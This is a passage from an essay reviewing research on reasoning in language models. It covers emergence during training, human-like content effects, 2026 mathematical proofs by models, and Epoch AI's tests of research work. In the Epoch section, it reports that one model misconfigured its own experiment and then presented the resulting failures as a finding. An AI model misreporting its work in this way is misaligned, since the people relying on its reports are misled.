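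As the networks got larger, the share of them that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the share of successes rises from 20% to 50% to 80% across three sizes. The average score then rises from 22% to 47.5% to 73%. But a researcher who trained only one network of each size might get 5%, 5% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears suddenly at the third size.

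Some changes with size were abrupt, however. Networks with a single layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, no matter how wide they were, and the successful group appeared once the networks had three layers.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model "firmly either knows or does not know a given concept". This is the clearest support for a binary view in these studies, though it concerns single concepts. They found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, after resetting parts of its upper layers at random and retraining it 80 times on news text and MMLU questions. One group of retrained models scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Because the split reflects whether the models learned the format, it provides little evidence about reasoning.

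Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when such abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a family of language models saved every 1,000 updates, and compared ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared in the prompt. The probability of the right number typically stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump differed between seeds, and some of the smaller models never showed one. Larger models showed it earlier on average, and every model of the two largest sizes showed it.

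The researchers also took the attention patterns from the copy saved just after a leap and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. This gave the earlier copy most of the new ability. So in these cases, a particular mechanism did form quickly. But repeating a sequence is at most a small component of reasoning, and the models were tiny by current standards.

### Combining information in larger models

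In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a harder skill through the training of larger models. Their prompts defined endings for made-up words, such as -or for "big", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". The model saw three of the four possible combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and had to give the missing one, "big many wug". The right answer is wug-or-nak, but a model that copies the nearest example will answer wug-or-um.

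In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the nearest example at first influenced the answer more than the word "many" did. This reversed after 336 to 630 billion tokens of training. But the model began to beat chance at picking the right form from four options only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and to produce it without options only at about 3.6 trillion. The point at which this model "learned to combine" the endings therefore varies tenfold, depending on the measure. Of the 16 series of models the researchers followed, 11 never passed the study's accuracy criterion.

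In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In one test, the prompt listed three people with their birth years, then three more whose birth years it gave only indirectly, as matching someone's in the first group. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of this advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Without the unrelated text, all the models could repeat a birth year that was stated directly in the prompt. Allen-Zhu tested the models before any training for reasoning, so the result shows how slowly they learn this skill from ordinary text, not what finished products can do.

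In that test, the facts were in the prompt. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied facts that a model has to recall. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. One model answered 97% of questions about single facts but only 1% of questions such as "When was Y's closest friend born?"

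The researchers then added training text that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mixture of formats, the model answered 76% of new two-fact questions about those people, but only 1% of those about everyone else and 1% of questions that required three facts. Nine ways of writing the extra text all failed to improve its answers about people who weren't in that text. The results depended on whether a person had appeared in combined facts at all, though Ye and colleagues found that models learn a combination sooner if its second fact appears more often in second position.

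Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can't combine facts about someone unless its training text already combines them. This is probably too strong. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment of Wang and colleagues and also showed the model each single fact with a placeholder token in front, which moved the fact to the position of a second step. The model then learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, though it still needed examples of other facts being combined. The experiment used a small network and artificial symbols, but it shows that the failure to combine such facts is not a fixed limit of transformers.

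Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that a model learns to chain steps from training text in which the next token depends only on the last few. One can draw such text as a de Bruijn graph, in which each point is a short run of recent tokens and each link adds a token. A solution is a route through the graph, and a model that has learned the links can follow routes it has never seen.

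For a simple case, suppose that a solution passes through ten stages with three possible states at each, and that any state can lead to any state at the next stage. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes but only 81 links. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if training examples are random routes, the expected number needed to cover a share 1 − ε of all routes is at most

(number of links)/ε

where covering a route means that each of its links appears in some example. To cover 95% of the routes here, 81/0.05 = 1,620 examples are enough. If each token depended on everything before it, there would be no shared links, and the model would have to learn the routes separately.

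The researchers tested this by training a language model with 1.5 billion weights to solve equations in writing. Some versions wrote the current equation after every operation, so the next step depended only on recent text. These versions were more accurate and needed fewer examples, but they tended to carry mistakes from one equation into the next. Versions that listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", did no better than a model trained to answer without any steps. The researchers could vary how often the model wrote the equation between these extremes, so they describe pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as "two ends of a spectrum".

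### Sudden mechanisms and gradual averages

Most changes that look sudden occur in a single training run on a single task, as when a Pythia model begins to continue repeated sequences. The mechanism may have been developing for a long time before it affected the answers, as it did in the grokking experiments. Some changes within a run are gradual. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tracked what probes could detect inside a model during training. Distinctions that depend on one word became detectable within 1,000 updates, while those that depend on several words together emerged more gradually.

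The average success rate across many runs or tasks usually rises gradually because different mechanisms form at different times. If a test drew equally on 1,000 mechanisms that each switched on at a random moment in training, the average score would rise in almost a straight line.

An average can still jump if many tasks depend on the same mechanism. A model that hasn't learned the multiple-choice format fails in all 57 subjects of MMLU, and learning the format can raise all 57 scores together. If reasoning were a single ability that switched on, we would expect arithmetic, logic and combining facts to jump at about the same time. The training studies instead found that a model can learn to combine some facts but not others, and can learn the parts of one small skill trillions of tokens apart. Sudden change therefore supports a binary view of some individual mechanisms, but not of reasoning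 as a whole.

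## Is human reasoning patchy in the same way?

Much of the case against reasoning in language models rests on cases where a model solves one problem and fails another that has the same logical structure. Sceptics conclude that the model was not reasoning about either, which assumes that a real reasoner would solve both. If people also solve one and fail the other, then either the assumption is wrong or people don't reason.

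Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1960s. They call it a content effect when people reason better or worse depending on a problem's subject, even though the logical form stays the same.

### Four cards

The best-known example is the Wason selection task. A person sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and has to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The cards to turn over are the D, which might not have a 3 behind it, and the 7, because a D behind it would break the rule. Most people choose the D and the 3, but nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of people usually get it right. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment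 in which even mathematicians scored below 50%.

The task gets much easier, though its logic stays the same, if the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Given cards for beer, soda, age 25 and age 16, many more people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of the task to people and to five language models of the time, including GPT-3.5. Everyone had to pick exactly two cards, so a guess had a one in six chance of being right. Overall, people did no better than chance. The slowest 15% of people did beat chance, but only when the rule was realistic. The models were generally more accurate than people and also tended to do better with realistic rules. Their mistakes were somewhat different, in that they picked the two cards the rule mentions less often than people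 did, and more often picked a card like the F, which the rule doesn't apply to.

Abe and colleagues tested nine newer models on 80 rules about duties, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if blood is spilled, and 80 arbitrary rules about cards. All nine did better on the duties. These are the results for five of them, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Rules about duties | Arbitrary rules |
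|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 70.0% |

The best of these models did far better on arbitrary rules than people usually do, but it still had a content effect of 30 points.

People tend to pick the cards that a rule mentions. This habit, called matching bias, sometimes produces the right answer. If the rule is that a card with a D does *not* have a 3 on the other side, the D and the 3 are the cards to check. Abe and colleagues conclude that models share this bias. That fits the weaker models, but the strongest ones made almost no mistakes on rules about duties, and their mistakes on arbitrary rules more often involved cards that the rule did not mention.

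### Believable conclusions

People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Suppose that all students read and that some people who read are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, and most people can see this. If "are professors" becomes "write essays", many people accept the argument, although it has the same invalid form. Lampinen and colleagues found this belief bias in people and in all five models they tested. The models also tended to misjudge the arguments that people misjudged more often.

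The bias has almost disappeared in some later models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 short arguments to 14 models. They measured belief bias as

(accuracy when logic and belief agree) − (accuracy when they conflict)

The result was positive for 12 of the 14 models. It was below 2 percentage points for the four most accurate models, which got at least 99% of the arguments right, and reached 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

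The figure for Llama is probably misleading. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. Their totals imply that the argument was invalid in 64 of the 82 cases where logic and belief agreed, but in only 20 of the 78 where they conflicted. A program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% and 26% respectively, an apparent belief bias of 52 points, despite having no beliefs. Llama called about nine in ten arguments invalid, so this tendency could explain most of its apparent bias. It can't explain the results of the best models, which were nearly perfect on both kinds of argument.

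Belief bias may not be a flaw in everyday life. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, suggest that it might be unfair to criticize models for this bias, because human reasoning also includes drawing tentative conclusions from limited information. People have good reason to consider what is plausible when they draw such conclusions.

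### Soup on the table

Most everyday thinking involves no explicit rules of logic. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short two-choice questions about ordinary causes and effects and used them to test 142 people and 46 language models. Each person answered 55 questions. People got 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%.

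In one question, a pot of soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and people and models must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both almost always choose "warmer", which is right. In another version, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove. It should get colder, but both often still choose "warmer". People do much better when the question is reversed. When told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they correctly infer that it was on the table.

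People's answers depended on the kind of food or drink, which shouldn't matter. In a follow-up, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Similarly, if a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali. People got 58% of such questions right for nearby objects and 64% for distant places such as Chicago.

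The researchers sorted the questions into 22 groups by topic and by whether they asked for a cause or an effect. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, matched people best. Across the groups, its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. Within groups, the match on individual questions was only moderate. Gemma was right just 61% of the time, and the most accurate models resembled people less, which is partly inevitable because a model that makes few mistakes can't make many of the same mistakes as people.

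Some of these answers may not be mistakes in reasoning. People rarely mention turning on a stove unless it matters, so a reader might assume the soup was meant to be heated, just as the detail about smaller kiwis might lead a model to leave them out. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous. But this ambiguity can't easily explain why people answer differently about coffee and stew, because both questions mention the stove.

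They also checked whether people were simply not paying attention. A second group of 70 people answered the questions, later retried the ones they had got wrong, and explained their second answers. Participants tended to repeat their mistakes and gave reasons for them. The correlation between accuracy on the first and second attempts was 0.60. Random guessing would not produce this consistency, but misreading might, because someone who skims the question and pictures the soup on the stove could easily do so twice.

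### What makes a model answer like a person?

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the resemblance inside the models by studying attention heads, which are parts of the network that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. They also call these heads neurons.

The researchers altered each question in two ways, changing either the relation that determines the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", or a detail that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They then ran the model on the original question, replaced one head's activations with those it had produced for an altered version, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers moved. They classed heads that responded more to the irrelevant details as content-sensitive and heads that responded more to the relation as abstract.

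The activity of Gemma's content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than that of its abstract heads. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models in which the researchers tried this.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer like people because they match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern matching too. The evidence for the claim about models is fairly good. Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the models' answers less like people's, but it also made them less accurate, so some of the change might come from general damage. The claim about people is weaker because nobody can switch off parts of a person's brain in this way, so it assumes that similar answers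 come from similar processes.

### Riddles without the trick

In another experiment, people and models made opposite mistakes. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer is simply that Monday is the next day.

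Nine models answered every riddle and every altered version ten times. A hundred people each answered three riddles and three altered versions on paper, with no time limit.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the altered riddles they got wrong. People adjusted better to the kind of question, looking for a trick in 63% of the genuine riddles and 12% of the altered ones, compared with 83% and 50% for the models.

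Memory explains part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each continue 43% of the genuine riddles almost word for word when given the first 40% of the text. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But remembering a riddle doesn't force a model to repeat the old answer. Gemini had memorized as many riddles as Claude and still did better than people on the altered versions.

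Fascendini and colleagues infer that people respond to what a problem requires, while models respond to what it looks like. But the comparison isn't quite even. The researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the study can't show whether people who had memorized the trick would also apply it in the wrong place. People could also take as long as they liked, while the models answered with their thinking modes off. A long chain of thought might have helped the models.

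The riddles and the soup could both reflect a preference for the familiar. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the cowboy takes "Sunday" to mean the day, and a model that has read the riddle many times takes it to mean the horse. In the soup question, people and models share the familiar expectation that turning on a stove heats food, so they make the same mistake.

### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

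People and models often make mistakes on the same everyday stories. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people and eight models to choose the better of two explanations for what happened in a short story. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Models also tended to write more about the stories that took people longer, even after Arthur controlled for text length. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning rather than recalling answers. But people did no better than chance on the stories DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, so the answers marked correct for those stories may be debatable.

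People and models agree less about visual puzzles. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few colored grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to find the rule behind each wrong answer. They took a program for the correct rule and had a language model edit a few lines until the program produced that wrong answer. This worked for about half of people's wrong answers and a slightly larger share of the models'.

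People's and models' mistaken rules both tended to be too simple, and often fit only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was using the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to color the rarest shape red, but many people colored the shape furthest to the right, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

People and models can go wrong in similar ways, but they mostly failed different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates on the puzzles and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between models it was 0.49 to 0.82, though some of these comparisons were between one model's results at different levels of effort.

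People and models can also get similar scores with different strengths. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and models play a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for a while and then names the unusual one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best models. Several reasoning models were at least as good as people at drawing conclusions from the results they had seen, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press next.

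### When is a mistake only a slip?

In an earlier experiment that Studdiford and Lupyan describe, people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones sometimes said that 798 was odd. We would still say that they know what an even number is, and that their performance fell short of their competence on that occasion.

The same could be true of a model, but the distinction is easy to abuse. Someone who thinks that only people reason can call every human mistake a slip and every model mistake proof of incompetence, and an AI enthusiast can do the opposite. Neither view could then be proved wrong, because its holder can dismiss any failure by the system they favor as a slip.

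To avoid this, we have to decide in advance what counts as a slip and apply the same test to people and models. A slip should become rarer when the solver has more time, a reason to be careful or a way of writing things down. By this test, many human errors on the Wason task are more than slips. Lampinen and colleagues offered some people a bonus for getting it right, but this had no significant effect. People who took longer were more accurate on realistic rules, but even the slowest stayed near chance on arbitrary ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's difficulty with implausible nested sentences looks more like a slip, because it mostly disappeared when the model could write more before answering.

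Another test is whether the solver recognizes the mistake afterward. Studdiford and Lupyan say that people who get the direction of the painting wrong can step back and see their error. This is plausible, but their retest doesn't show it, because people who repeated a mistake often defended it.

### The same mistake can have different causes

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that language models might show content effects, as people do, because they learn from text that people wrote and imitate the faulty inferences in it. Alternatively, both people and models might have learned to rely on what is plausible because it usually works. People mostly deal with familiar situations, and models mostly predict text that describes them. If the second explanation were right, we could learn more about how people reason from the resemblance.

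Shared errors defeat the simplest argument against the models, which is that failing one version of a problem after solving another proves that a system can't reason. The same argument would prove that most people who have tried the Wason task can't reason. But shared errors don't show that the models reason, because a model might fail in the same places as people and still get its right answers in a different way.

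People can also make themselves more reliable. Someone who is unsure about the four cards can write down what might be on the back of each and check which possibilities would break the rule. People also learn long multiplication, draw diagrams to test arguments and ask others to check their work. Models have rough equivalents, such as writing a chain of thought or running a program, though their answers sometimes don't reflect what they have written. A fair comparison would therefore allow both people and models their usual aids, or allow neither any.

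Reasoning aids only help people who realize they need them. Most of the mathematicians who failed the Wason task could probably have proved the right answer if they had thought to write it out. Studdiford and Lupyan know of no evidence that training in formal methods improves everyday reasoning of the kind they tested.

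## What do research-level proofs show about models that still fail at other work?

Much of the evidence against reasoning in language models comes from systems that newer ones have surpassed. The maze experiments used networks with 380 million weights, and the models that collapsed on Apple's puzzles date from around the start of 2025. In 2026, language models proved results that mathematicians had wanted for decades. Yet that year's best models could not do ordinary research work to the standard that one research group expects of its staff.

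The credit a model deserves for a proof depends on what people and proof-checking software contributed. Those contributions differed a lot among three of the year's main results.

### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbors and each pair involves two points. Shrinking the spacing to a fifth of a unit gives about 6n, because each point then has twelve others one unit away. Four of them are five steps along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps along one axis and four along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5².

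With the best choice of scale for each n, the number of pairs grows like

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement. In May 2026, as OpenAI (2026) announced, one of its models disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014. That sounds tiny, but it never shrinks, so with enough points the new arrangements beat the grid by any factor one likes.

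The grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this number system with more complicated ones that have more symmetries, and so more differences of length one. To show that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which specialists in algebraic number theory already knew well.

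OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies. People chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Outside mathematicians also checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

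The model apparently made the discovery without proof-checking software. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether it had used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, he replied that people don't use Lean when they reason.

### About 4,000 open problems

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The 372 results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

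People chose the problems but did little to help the model solve them. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

The model made progress on 9.3% of 4,000 problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. Few if any mathematicians could match that, although the same score would be terrible on a school exam. In item response theory, with a discrimination of 1, this success rate means that a typical problem is 2.3 units above the model's ability. The same model would solve 94% of problems that were five units easier. The 9.3% therefore measures the model's ability relative to the difficulty of these problems, and we can't use it to decide whether the model reasons without picking an arbitrary pass mark.

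The 9.3% figure also doesn't show how consistent the model is. If the model had a 9.3% chance of solving each problem, a second attempt at all 4,000 would bring the total solved to about 710. If it could reliably solve 372 problems and had no chance on the rest, a second attempt would add nothing. Even the unit distance problem has a success rate. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computing.

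### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, so people probably contributed more to this proof than to OpenAI's results.

A prose draft of the proof ran past 250,000 pages, according to *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026). Reading it at two minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take almost three years, so software had to do the checking. Alpöge posted the proof as Lean code, which compiled within hours, meaning that the software accepted every step.

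### Could the models have stored the answers?

A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. On the unit distance problem, its training text would have been misleading, because most mathematicians who wrote about Erdős's conjecture believed it. If the model had favored the most likely-looking answer, as GPT-4 often did with ciphers, it would have answered that the conjecture was true.

Looser pattern matching is harder to rule out, but the length of the proofs counts against it. By the formula for accumulated slips, (1 − p)ⁿ, a proof with 1,000 steps has at least an even chance of being free of errors only if the model gets fewer than 0.07% of the steps wrong. Text that merely resembled mathematics would almost certainly contain an error in a proof that long.

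The argument from novelty is weaker for the October collection, which has hundreds of less famous problems. Solutions to some of them may exist in old papers that nobody had connected with the question, and a model could have read those papers. This is unlikely to explain most of the 372 results, and it can't explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Proofs also avoid a problem with tests that mark only final answers, which a model can pass despite faulty working. GPT-4, for example, sometimes got a multiplication right after making mistakes in its working. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta that people want "the right answer for the right reason". A proof consists of its working, so a correct proof can't contain faulty steps that cancel out. The model may still have found its steps in a very unusual way. Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold,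 Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which works through statistical associations that nobody understands.

### Known methods, many attempts and outside checks

Sceptics can accept that all these proofs are correct and still doubt that the models reasoned their way to them. A system might produce the same proofs by recombining known methods over many attempts, with an external check to reject the bad ones.

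The unit distance proof consists of known tools. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Bubeck saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts noted that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that apply to other problems. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who worked on the companion paper, said that AI systems can try all the known methods and persist with treacherous ones longer than people can.

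The number theorist Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quotes, instead credits the models with "original ingenious ideas". The disagreement is partly about what counts as original, since the models used old tools on a question about points in the plane where those tools hadn't been used before. Mathematicians also get many results by applying a known tool where nobody had thought to use it, so recombining known ideas doesn't by itself distinguish the models from people.

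A rare success can look typical when a model attempts many problems. If a model had a 0.1% chance of solving any given open problem, it would solve about four out of 4,000, and anyone who saw only those four would overestimate its success rate. The unit distance proof came from a larger set of problems, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. But a 0.1% chance on each of 4,000 problems would not produce 372 results.

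Outside checking has a bigger effect. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right only half the time. Working alone, it has practically no chance of completing the proof correctly. If a perfect checker rejects every wrong step and the model gets up to 20 independent tries at each, its chance rises to 99.9%. Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta that the best systems work partly because ordinary software often guides and verifies their output. A flawless proof from such a system therefore doesn't show that the model inside it is reliable.

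However, Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful, and valid but pointless steps can be added to a proof forever. If there were ten valid steps at each point and only one led toward the conclusion, random choices would complete a 100-step proof once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Alpöge may have supplied much of the direction for the Riemann proof, but the models supplied almost all of it for the unit distance proof and most of the October results. So outside checking explains why a finished proof has no errors much better than it explains how the model found the proof.

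### Proofs about nothing in particular

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models released since late 2024 on elementary logic. Models had to write proofs, check them and fill in missing parts across 15 tasks, together called ProofGrid.

Many of the tasks use a very small language for natural deduction, a style of proof in which each line is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. From "if p then q" and "p", one may write "q". The letters don't stand for anything, so knowing a lot of mathematics helps little. The problems and proofs are at most a few pages long, so lack of space doesn't explain a model's failure. A program checks the proofs, ignoring small departures from the notation, and finds the first real error.

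Scores on ProofGrid differed much more than scores on MATH 500, a set of competition problems that asks only for final answers.

| Model | MATH 500 | A basic proof-writing task in ProofGrid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The table shows that models with nearly equal scores for answers can differ greatly in their proofs. It doesn't prove that answering and proving are different abilities, because GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model and MATH 500 is too easy to separate the models properly. These models are from 2025, and newer ones do well on several of the easier ProofGrid tasks. In May 2026, the hardest tasks were still far from solved, especially those that require keeping track of many combinations at once or building a proof from very small steps.

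Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that the leading models often had a good strategy for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out. Models, even the top ones, also often wrote a step that they rejected when given it on its own. In the middle of a proof, for example, a model might conclude "p" from "if p then q" and "q", although it would correctly call this inference invalid if asked.

The models can recognize these mistakes, so the mistakes look more like slips than ignorance of the rules. Such slips matter less when a program or a colleague points them out. This may partly explain why models can contribute to enormous proofs and still fail short ones they have to get right without help.

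### Ordinary research work

Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders checked the results against the requirements Epoch sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average.

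Epoch published results for newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gives averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

A model that fails every task may still meet many of the requirements, because missing a single one can be enough to fail a task. But the requirements that models meet may be the easier ones, as Hong and her coauthors pointed out about the October scores.

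The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Critics had accused Apple's researchers of much the same mistake. Despite having seen many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 designed a chart too cluttered to read easily. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

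Epoch has also tested whether models can invent a way of training AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which recent models tried to match the gains from a new method that people had devised and the models had never seen. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the improvement. This is a reason not to generalize from the mathematical results to other research, although it concerns a single method.

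The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed only 15.8% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system completed 2.5% when the test first came out. Anthropic has released better models since Fable 5. Many of the projects involve animation, audio or 3D design, so a failure may have little to do with reasoning.

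In Epoch's October tests, the models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and analyzing data, than at open-ended ones that depend on judgment, as one would expect from Kambhampati's account of how models improve. Developers can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct, so they can easily reward success in training, but there is no equally simple test of whether an experiment was worth doing.

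### High on one scale, or uneven?

Some of the contrast may come from comparing different models, since the model behind the October manuscripts was unreleased and Epoch tested public ones. GPT-6 Astra is a better case because the same model produced both a success and a failure. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that it set a mathematics record of 170 on an index Epoch calculates from many tests. It was also the model that mistook its own faulty token limit for a discovery.

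A single scale could still account for this contrast. Designing a good experiment might be harder for a language model than proving a theorem, even if most people would find it easier. A model could then rank very high on the scale and still fall short of what some everyday research tasks require. But a single scale can't explain why one model beats another at some tasks and loses to it at others. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering, where it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, roughly tied on the overall index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks.

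A three-point difference on the index may not mean much, since Fable 5.1's own overall score differed by two points between Lee's analysis (164) and Epoch's October newsletter (166). The 17-point gap is harder to dismiss, though it comes from a small number of tasks. The leading models are also all near the top in most areas. These results fit an uneven profile somewhat better than a single scale, which agrees with the statistical evidence of one general ability alongside several narrower ones.

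The strongest models can do mathematics that is clearly beyond "basic", and Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But "basic" can also refer to habits that more advanced work depends on, such as checking whether an experiment failed because of its setup. The strongest models have those habits less reliably than one would expect from their proofs. We usually assume that a person who can do advanced work has mastered the basics, but we can't safely assume this of a language model.

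## When does partial success justify saying that a model reasons?

When a language model fails an easy problem, sceptics often conclude that it doesn't reason, and when it solves a hard one, enthusiasts conclude that it does. New results keep providing examples for both sides. According to Quanta Magazine, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Soon afterward, research from the Santa Fe Institute found that such models could use "surface-level 'shortcuts'" to do very well on visual puzzles meant to test reasoning.

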